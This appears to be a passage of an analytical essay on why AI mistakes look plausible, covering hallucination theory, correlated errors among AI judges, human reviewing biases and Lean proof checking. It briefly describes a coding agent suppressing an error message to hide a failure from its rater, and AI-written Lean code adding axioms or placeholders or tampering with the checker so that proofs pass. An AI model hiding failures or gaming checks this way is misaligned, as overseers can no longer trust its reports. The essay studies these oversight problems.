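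Made-up references were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala noted a case in which a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases. The result about one-off facts does not easily explain invented references, because people usually mention a publication many times, for instance on the author's website, in library catalogs and in other papers. One-offs should therefore be rare, and models should seldom have to guess.

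Kalai and Vempala concluded that these errors are not statistically necessary. The *Nature* version attributes them to a poor model, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is consistent with the general bound, because a model that stores titles badly will also do badly at Is-It-Valid. But it makes the theory less informative, because the bound holds whatever causes the errors, and only the result about one-off facts predicts where they will occur.

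Models also make mistakes when the input contains all the information they need. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Similarly, a model may summarize a source and get its dates wrong. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such errors, since checking the summary against the source would catch them.

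Coding agents make many mistakes about information they could have looked up, such as the false claims about existing code that Wang and colleagues found. It may still be fair to call these claims guesses, but the agent could have avoided them by checking the file. The view fits hidden failures even less well, because an agent that suppresses an error message, as in the software installation example, has seen the information and kept it from the rater.

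Some of the theory's simplifications also matter more for long pieces of work than for answers about birthdays. It classifies every output as either valid or wrong, so a report with one false date counts the same as one with fifty. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) restates Is-It-Valid in its own terms and argues for graded scores instead. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores the size of an error, which means it treats the two mailing lists as equally wrong.

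A deeper objection is to the 2024 paper's assumption that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that under this assumption a model would almost never guess correctly. Because some untested ideas in science are much more promising than others, they add a group of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. Among these candidates, the expected number of discoveries for each hallucination lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes one discovery per hallucination on average.

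Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models that had seen more one-off facts in training made more correct discoveries. So the gaps in knowledge that produce hallucinations can also produce useful guesses, and a model that never guessed would produce neither.

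This version probably suits instructions better than the original. A model that is 70% sure what a requester means will be right about seven times in ten, and most users would not want it to stop and ask about every word. Its wrong guesses will be sensible readings too, so they may be hard to tell apart from the right ones.

### Whether benchmarks now penalize guessing

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, scores a wrong patch the same as an admission of uncertainty.

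The *Nature* version appeared in April 2026 but relies on the same survey, so it is poor evidence about what has happened since. It does mention one newer practice, the "net score" in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. This score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

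The results of some newer tests include the rate of wrong answers as well as accuracy. The website Live in the Future gives results from one of them, AA-Omniscience, for three models from earlier in 2026. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all had an accuracy of about 57%, but their hallucination rates were 86%, 50% and 36%. These rates are presumably shares of the questions that a model didn't get right, since 57% and 86% can't both be shares of all questions. If so, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and Claude Opus 4.7 to about 15%, a difference that a ranking by accuracy wouldn't show.

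## The view that reviewers share the model's expectations

Reviewers seldom redo a job from scratch. They compare a model's output with what such work usually looks like, which is much the same thing a language model has learned to predict from text that people wrote. When the usual reading of a request is wrong, the model and the reviewer make the same mistake.

Suppose the manager of the online shop asks a colleague in marketing to check her mailing list. He also takes "inactive" to mean that someone has bought nothing for a year, so even a careful check doesn't lead him to question that definition, and he approves the list.

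On this view, reviewers would miss convincing errors even if no judge had ever selected for them, and even if the answer was in a file that both the agent and the reviewer could have opened. The missed errors should cluster on tasks where the usual answer is wrong.

### How shared weak spots defeat a second check

Engineers who study software reliability worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1980s. Call a(x) the probability that the author of a piece of work makes an error on task x, and m(x) the probability that the reviewer would miss an error on that task. The probability that an error is both made and missed on the task is a(x) × m(x). Averaged over all tasks, this gives:

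P(made and missed) = average of a × average of m + Cov(a, m)

The last term is the covariance of a and m across tasks. It is positive if the reviewer tends to miss more errors on tasks where the author tends to make more, and negative if the reviewer tends to miss fewer on those tasks.

In an invented example, one task in ten is unusual in a way that misleads both people:

| | Share of tasks | Author errs | Reviewer would miss an error | Error made and missed |
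|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Unusual tasks | 10% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| All tasks | 100% | 9.8% | 17% | 6.6% |

If the author and the reviewer failed independently, multiplying their average failure rates, 9.8% and 17%, would give missed errors on about 1.7% of tasks. The true figure is about 6.6%, almost four times as high. The covariance accounts for the other 4.9 percentage points, and about 97% of the missed errors are on the unusual tasks.

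In a trial, this reviewer would catch 83% of errors planted at random across all the tasks. But the author's own errors fall mostly on the unusual tasks, and she misses 67% of those. A false acceptance rate measured on planted errors can therefore be much too low.

A different reviewer might also miss 17% of planted errors, but miss 10% on unusual tasks and about 18% on ordinary ones. He would let errors through on only 1.1% of tasks, about a sixth as many as the other reviewer, even though both miss the same share of planted errors overall.

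The formula comes from work on programs that several people write separately. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) considers programmers drawn from a single pool, so one function gives the probability that any of their programs fails on a given input. The covariance then becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that even when the programmers never speak to each other, their programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

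*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. What is hard with one method may be easy with another, so the covariance can be smaller or even negative.

None of this explains why the weak spots overlap. Shared expectations would produce a positive covariance, but so would tasks that are difficult for everyone. Evidence for the view has to show people or models making the same mistake, not just having trouble with the same tasks.

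### Twenty-seven programs and an argument

The best-known test dates from 1986, when some engineers hoped to make software extremely reliable by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote, a method called N-version programming. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

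Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared faults seem to come from shared assumptions. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in ordinary mathematics but not when the program compares numbers with limited precision. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 0 degrees but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. A competent reviewer could easily accept either mistake.

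About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One possible reason, Knight and Leveson suggest, is that compilers and tests catch people's individual slips but miss the misconceptions they share. If so, shared expectations and selection by a judge would reinforce each other.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a small classroom project with too little testing, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

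In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA study never tested for independence, and that two programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults. They also point to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a process close to UCLA's and included one of their critics, and which also found that failures were not independent.

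On that question, Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger argument. But separate versions still help, although people sometimes cite their result as proof that such versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that groups of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. From the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, the ratio is nearer 18. Voting therefore helped a good deal, but far less than the factor of around 600 expected if the programs had failed independently.

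Experiments of this kind are becoming cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many versions of a program, now that each one costs so little.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about misreadings, though. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that caused trouble in an earlier study, and they answered the students' questions by e-mail. The students mostly understood the task and shared blind spots in carrying it out. When the request is unclear, talking to the requester may help more than writing another version. Littlewood and colleagues mention that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft partly because keeping the versions separate would have restricted contact between software and system engineers. Boeing saw that contact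 as an important defense against errors in the requirements.

### What people overlook, and why

Psychologists have found several ways competent people miss errors. Only some involve expectations, and those need different remedies from the others.

The Moses illusion is the clearest example of expectation hiding an error. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Participants read each question aloud, and the instructions warned them that some questions might have something wrong with them. But 81% of those who knew the story answered "two" without noticing that the question should have named Noah. Hardly anyone makes this mistake if the name in the question is Nixon. People miss the error with Moses because he resembles Noah, another old man from the Bible whose story involves God and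 water.

Misreading "inactive" as "bought nothing for a year" can go unnoticed in the same way because it is close to what the manager meant, unlike "lives in Portugal". The illusion also shows that people can know the right answer and still miss a wrong one.

The evidence from proofreading is more mixed. In *Detection Errors on the Word The*, Healy (1976) had students circle every letter *t* in a passage, and they missed it unusually often in "the". She argues that people recognize very common words as whole units and don't examine the letters. Familiarity with a whole text has less consistent effects. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) found that students were worse at spotting errors in their own essays than in other people's. But in *Proofreading Familiar Text*, Levy (1983) found that people who had already read a passage detected more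 of its errors. A reviewer who knows what normal work looks like may therefore be better at catching departures from it. This is a difficulty for a simple version of the view, although shared expectations hide errors that look normal, and most typing errors don't look normal.

Anchoring has a different source. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of numbers rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

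Anchoring doesn't depend on shared expectations. A number from a spun wheel can shift people's estimates about the United Nations, even though nobody expects the wheel to be informative. Seeing a model's answer first can likewise sway a reviewer who would have reached a different one alone. Working out an answer before looking at the model's should help if anchoring is the problem, but it won't help much if the reviewer shares the model's expectations, since she'll reach the same answer by herself.

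Automation bias is mainly about trust and effort. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it. They had the information and training to notice the error, but they had stopped checking as carefully.

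So the Moses illusion, and to some extent Healy's missed letters, support the idea that errors are hard to see when they fit what the reader expects. Anchoring and automation bias are other reasons to doubt reviewers, and would apply even if people and models had entirely different expectations. None of the participants in these studies was checking a language model's work, but later experiments have tested that directly.

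### AI models make many of the same mistakes

When the reviewer is another model, researchers can measure the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

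Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But the view concerns tempting wrong answers, and this measure captures them better than a count of joint failures does. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement in errors among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even ones from different companies.

They then used models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own.

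In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose answers on a multiple-choice version of the questions resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, they also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, but the study can't show what causes the similarity.

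Those models are now old, but newer ones show signs of the same thing. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 questions, each in English and Turkish. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. On each of the five questions that got more than one wrong answer, the wrong answers were all the same. One question asked for the smallest human chromosome, and five of the ten answers were chromosome 22. The right answer is 21, but teachers long taught that it was 22, and many human reviewers would probably accept 22.

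Five questions is a very small sample, and the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the results. Three of the five questions had only two errors each, which could have come from one model answering in both languages. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers stronger support, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

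Shared errors limit what a panel of judges can add. If each pair of judges has an average error correlation of r, then k judges carry about as much independent evidence as this number of unrelated ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If the judges were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

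Using different models as judges helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. But ten judges were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. A majority vote is also unlikely to correct a mistake that many models share. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

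Review by a second model still has some value, since 2.2 judges are better than one. But these results mean that agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it appears to be, most of all on questions where everyone finds the same answer obvious.

It is less clear that the overlap comes from shared expectations about what people want. Most of the studies use questions with fixed answers, so they measure shared errors of fact and reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to testing for shared expectations, because its judges had to apply written grading criteria. Two quite different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places. The paper lists possible causes including overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but the data can't separate them. If the humans disagreed, some of the shared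 "errors" may be defensible answers.

A different kind of check can do more than another judge of the same kind. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the covariance formula to two reviewers who might both miss a fault. They used data from an experiment in which 27 students read the code of two railway signalling programs and 36 others tested the programs by running them. Each program contained eight planted faults. For one program, the results were:

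| Two checks | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|
| Two people reading the code | 25.3% |
| Two people testing | 32.9% |
| One of each | 17.9% |

If reading and testing had failed independently, the last figure would have been 21.7%. The covariance was negative because testers often found the faults that readers missed. For the other program it was slightly positive, but one reader and one tester were still the best combination.

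For a misread request, the second check also has to start from a different reading. The agent's own test of the mailing list didn't.

### Why a requester might miss the misreading

The manager, unlike her colleague, knows what she meant by "inactive". She doesn't share the model's expectation about what the word means, so it isn't obvious why she would approve the list.

This view applies much less when the person who made the request checks the result against what she wanted, which is a serious limit. She often won't share the model's expectations. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers noticed and objected to thousands of misreadings. In the invented example, if the reviewer is the requester and misses only 20% of errors on the unusual tasks instead of 80%, missed errors fall from 6.6% of tasks to 1.8%.

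But a requester doesn't always make that comparison. If the agent's summary reads "removed 4,300 inactive customers", the manager will naturally take "inactive", her own word, in the sense she meant, unless the number seems too high. Like the people who knew about Noah, she has the knowledge she needs, but nothing in the sentence prompts her to use it. She may also focus on whether the file opens and the test passed, and assume that the agent did the right job.

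Sometimes the requester has no settled meaning to compare the output with. As the Qwen Team points out, people often can't say what they want until they see a counterexample. A manager with only a vague idea of "inactive" might look at a tidy list based on purchases and decide that this was what she meant. That might be a good outcome, or the list might have anchored her, and she would find it hard to tell which.

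Third-party reviewers, such as a colleague, an outside code reviewer or a second AI model, are in a much weaker position because they usually have only the request and the output. If the request is ambiguous and the output follows the most common reading, they won't find the error however carefully they check, unless they suspect that the requester meant something less common and ask. Raters in preference training are often in the same position.

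This also affects which remedies are worth trying. If the agent had written "I removed everyone who has bought nothing in the past year", the manager could have caught the misreading in seconds, but her colleague would have read the same sentence and agreed with it.

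## The view that AI mistakes are often odd and better checks can catch them

Sceptics doubt that AI mistakes are well explained by judges that miss errors, guesses at missing information and expectations shared with reviewers, all of which would leave mistakes that look sensible. They point out that many AI mistakes are bizarre, that people also make mistakes that look like correct work, and that a strict enough check would catch mistakes even when they look right.

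### Mistakes no person would make

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Their errors cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to being unsure. A language model's errors turn up in seemingly random places, and the model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. It might be as likely to write that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. Anyone using a model for a business problem therefore has to make sure that it reliably handles basic concepts such as money, as well as harder ones such as profitability.

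The essay is nearly two years old, and models now make far fewer mistakes this crude, but their mistakes can still be odd. Sous (2026) reports in *Is Physics Dead?* that the leading models still drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established when they work on research projects.

If most AI mistakes were like this, the other views would be hard to defend. A colleague in marketing may share the agent's idea of "inactive" but would reject an odd idea about cabbages. Human raters would mark it down too, so training should remove such claims.

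Terence Tao has remarked that errors in AI proofs are hard to see but look stupid once someone finds them, which suggests that a mistake can seem plausible at first and odd later. A claim about cabbages looks absurd at once because it contradicts something every reader knows. But if a proof divides by a quantity that it set to zero thirty pages earlier, each page looks fine by itself, and the step looks idiotic only to someone who has both pages in mind. Similarly, Schneier and Sanders warn that a model asked to double-check its work can produce an explanation that seems plausible but is ridiculous.

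Oddness can even make errors harder to find. Suppose a referee has time to check only 20 of a proof's 100 steps and picks the 20 hardest. A person might make 70% of their errors in those steps, while a model whose errors are spread evenly across the proof would make only 20% of its errors there. The referee would then miss 80% of the model's errors, even if she recognized every error in the steps she checked.

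Schneier and Sanders draw much the same conclusion. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments so that none stays inside the patient. These safeguards fit the mistakes people make, and Schneier and Sanders call for new ones that fit AI's mistakes. Their essay therefore supports the sceptics' claim that AI mistakes are odd, but not the claim that they are easy to catch.

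The essay also relies on examples rather than measurements of where errors occur. The studies of overlapping errors count against a strong version of its claim, because models whose errors were random wouldn't give the same wrong answer so often. The errors may still seem random to people if models fail on different questions from the ones people find hard.

This matters for one proposed remedy, asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts is wrong about 6% of the time. Repetition would have exposed the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but it wouldn't expose the misread mailing list if the agent took "inactive" to mean "no recent purchases" every time.

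Schneier and Sanders also suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalizing unintelligible ones more heavily during preference training. They expect existing safeguards to work better on human-like mistakes. If the selection argument is right, though, this training would remove the errors that people notice most easily and leave the convincing ones. Both predictions could come true, in which case reviewers would have a better idea of where to look for mistakes but would find them harder to recognize.

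### Human mistakes pass inspection too

People also publish wrong results that convince their reviewers. Howlett (2026), in *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made 'elemental' mistake*, describes a dispute over a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. The paper argued that matter is spread less evenly across the universe than cosmologists had thought. Till Sawala, a cosmologist at the University of Helsinki, became suspicious as soon as he heard the news, because the paper's conclusion contradicted a strong consensus. The criticism is that the paper rests on an elementary mistake. If so, the referees missed it, even though they had presumably studied the argument.

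To find out how common such errors are, researchers at MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, searched for mistakes in papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before peer review. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich and one of the researchers, describes the method in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). They had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from each paper and look for explicit counterexamples, meaning cases that meet a theorem's conditions but break its conclusion. The remaining steps were to verify each counterexample and grade its severity:

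| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Clear intent, but a gap in the literal statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

In the earlier group, 39 papers, or about 6%, had a major error. The authors had posted these papers as finished work, so most of them presumably believed their theorems. This 6% error rate is therefore the baseline for judging whether AI-written mathematics contains unusually many plausible errors.

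That baseline is rough. The search can find only false theorems, so it doesn't detect broken proofs of true ones. The model may also have missed some counterexamples or reported invalid ones. And some mathematicians were already using AI in 2025, so the papers aren't purely human work.

The drop in the later group rests on small numbers. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 papers would have had a major error, but the search found only two. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably run their own AI check and fixed what it found. He also raises the possibility that the search missed errors, because more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in those months and a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that a model wrote. This difficulty would be expected if AI authors and AI reviewers share weak spots.

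Papers about AI have similar problems. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published papers, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables. The checker found an average of 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so people almost certainly made those mistakes themselves. Experts reviewed 316 of the checker's findings and confirmed 263, or 83%. If that share holds for 2021, the average paper contained about three real mistakes that its authors and reviewers had missed, plus any that the checker missed.

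This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only AI makes plausible errors. But it doesn't show whether AI makes them more often than people do, which would require running the same search on AI-written and human-written papers about similar problems. It also doesn't account for the number of papers to check. If someone posts 700 papers in a day and 6% have major errors, experts have about 42 flawed papers to find.

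### What a proof checker guarantees

OpenAI came close to running that experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a single error in a plus or minus sign. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

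Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. These repairs and the withdrawals together affected a little over 2% of the manuscripts. The MathArena researchers found major errors in about 6% of mathematicians' papers, but they searched every paper in their sample for counterexamples, while the problems in OpenAI's manuscripts are only the ones that came to light within days. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that the model is more careful than mathematicians.

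The withdrawals do help the sceptics in another way. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in the proof language Lean, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn papers did.

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A mathematician, or more often now an AI model, writes a precise formal statement of the theorem and then its proof as code. Both can use definitions and results from Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics. Lean then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A step that relies on a wrong sign won't follow, so the proof won't compile.

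A reader may accept a step that begins with "clearly" without checking it, but Lean requires a derivation. This is the sceptics' best example, because a proof's plausibility has no effect on whether Lean accepts it.

The withdrawals are only weak evidence that Lean helps. The three withdrawn papers shared one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the mistake would probably have turned up in that group even if Lean were useless. The way the checking works is a better reason for confidence.

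There are ways around the check. In a post shortly before the solutions to the first round of First Proof were due, Tao warned that AI-written Lean code may add axioms beyond the standard three. In the worst case, a proof could assume what it is supposed to prove. He also warned of code that interferes with Lean's own workings. Code can also use the word "sorry", which *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, explains as a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it but issues a warning. Lean itself had a bug in 2026 that affected its soundness, the property that it never accepts a proof of something false.

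These are mostly technical problems with technical solutions, such as listing every axiom a proof uses. Running the check can also take some effort. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores.

### A perfect proof of the wrong statement

Tao also warns that a formal statement can differ subtly from the intended theorem, which can let a proof succeed on a technicality. This problem is harder to deal with, and the risk is higher if an AI model wrote both the statement and the proof.

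Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. The Lean version reads, in ordinary notation:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. But if someone asked a model to prove or disprove the statement, the model could disprove it in one line, and Lean would rightly accept the disproof. Nobody would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem was false, because mathematicians know it is true. With an open problem, they wouldn't already know the answer, so they wouldn't have that warning that the formal statement was wrong.

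Such gaps are common in ordinary mathematical writing. In the MathArena study, more than a quarter of the earlier papers had a theorem whose intent was clear but whose literal wording had a gap. Human readers fill these gaps easily, often without noticing them, but someone who formalizes the wording has to notice them.

Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. One of OpenAI's October results shows that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement of that theorem, by contrast, depends on about 5,600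 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

Xena argues that the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning has some merit, though it sounds circular. If one of the definitions were wrong, the list would probably leave out a group that exists, so the statement would be false and no proof would compile. The reasoning fails if a mistake makes a statement easier to prove instead of false.

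Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. In December, OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture raised the same issue. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the checked theorem supplies one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and someone who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean checked that result too.

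The best record of actual misreadings is *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Google DeepMind. The researchers gave an AI agent 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and its built-in checker accepted 212 answers. Human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were technically correct but solved a different problem from the one Erdős had meant, and 13 solved the intended problem.

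A perfect proof checker would have removed 137 of these 200 answers as flawed and left 63. The share of answers that solved the intended problem would have more than tripled, from 6.5% to 21%. But the share that were misreadings would also have risen, from 25% to 79%, because all 50 of them would have remained.

Most of the misreadings involved terms with more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had told the agent which conventions the website used. For example, "convolution", a way of combining two functions, has an additive and a Dirichlet version. For positive whole numbers, the additive version at 6 uses the pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while the Dirichlet version uses the pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. If both functions always equal 1, the additive version gives 5 and the Dirichlet version gives 4. A mathematician who expected one version could get a correct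 proof about the other, just as the manager got a well-tested list based on the wrong meaning of "inactive".

These misreadings were often easy to spot because they made a supposedly open problem trivial. But on problem 75, the agent correctly solved a problem that took real work, and the team learned only from outside experts that it wasn't the intended one. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had stated it wrongly, so a faithful translation into Lean would have preserved the mistake. Feng and colleagues found that checking whether solutions addressed the intended problem, and whether they were already in the literature, took longer than anything else.

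The agent and its instructions are now a year old, and a newer model might do better by asking about conventions or looking them up. But the same difficulty arises with formal proofs. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a Lean proof for a problem whose wording was ambiguous. Lean could confirm the proof, but people had to decide what the problem meant. Kevin Barreto, working with GPT-5.2 Pro, first obtained a solution to one version without knowing whether it was the one Erdős meant. After participants in an online forum agreed on the intended reading, Barreto asked the model to extend its argument, and it succeeded.

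AI benchmarks that rely on Lean face the same risk. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 formal problem statements that Epoch AI collected, including 18 it had AI write. The statements passed an initial review, but Epoch AI cautions that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. If a faulty statement is easier than the real problem, a model could get full credit without solving the real one.

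### When the checker's own mistakes look right

A proof checker can't verify most work, so a better check usually means a more thorough reader. That reader is increasingly another AI model, and the reader's objections can also be plausible but wrong.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared post on X whose author used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but most of them received only a shallow screening, for instance for plagiarism or leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

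Durrett, a computer scientist, relayed the assessment of Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia who checked a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first error on the list concerned a 2015 study of simulated galaxies. Larger galaxies tend to contain more heavy elements, and the study reported that its simulations matched observations of how this relation changed over time. Claude's objection was that the match depended on mixing calibrations, different methods of working out a galaxy's chemical content from its light.

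Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and not an error. He found the proposed correction barely readable. It also gave too much weight to one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are uncertain. Claude's objection is specific and technical, so it looks like expert criticism to an outsider. According to Durrett, experts quickly saw that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own.

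Durrett's account doesn't give a false alarm rate, because Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 claims and chose papers he already knew. It does show problems that sceptics can overlook. People had to spend time correcting the checker, and anyone who trusted the list would have thought worse of sound research.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Sous and colleagues had physicists regrade AI answers on leading physics tests, and concluded that the tests were broken and that the best models had nearly mastered them. Some apparent AI mistakes were therefore probably grading errors.

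Other AI checks have gone much better. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a paper of his own, and a co-author had already noticed it. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

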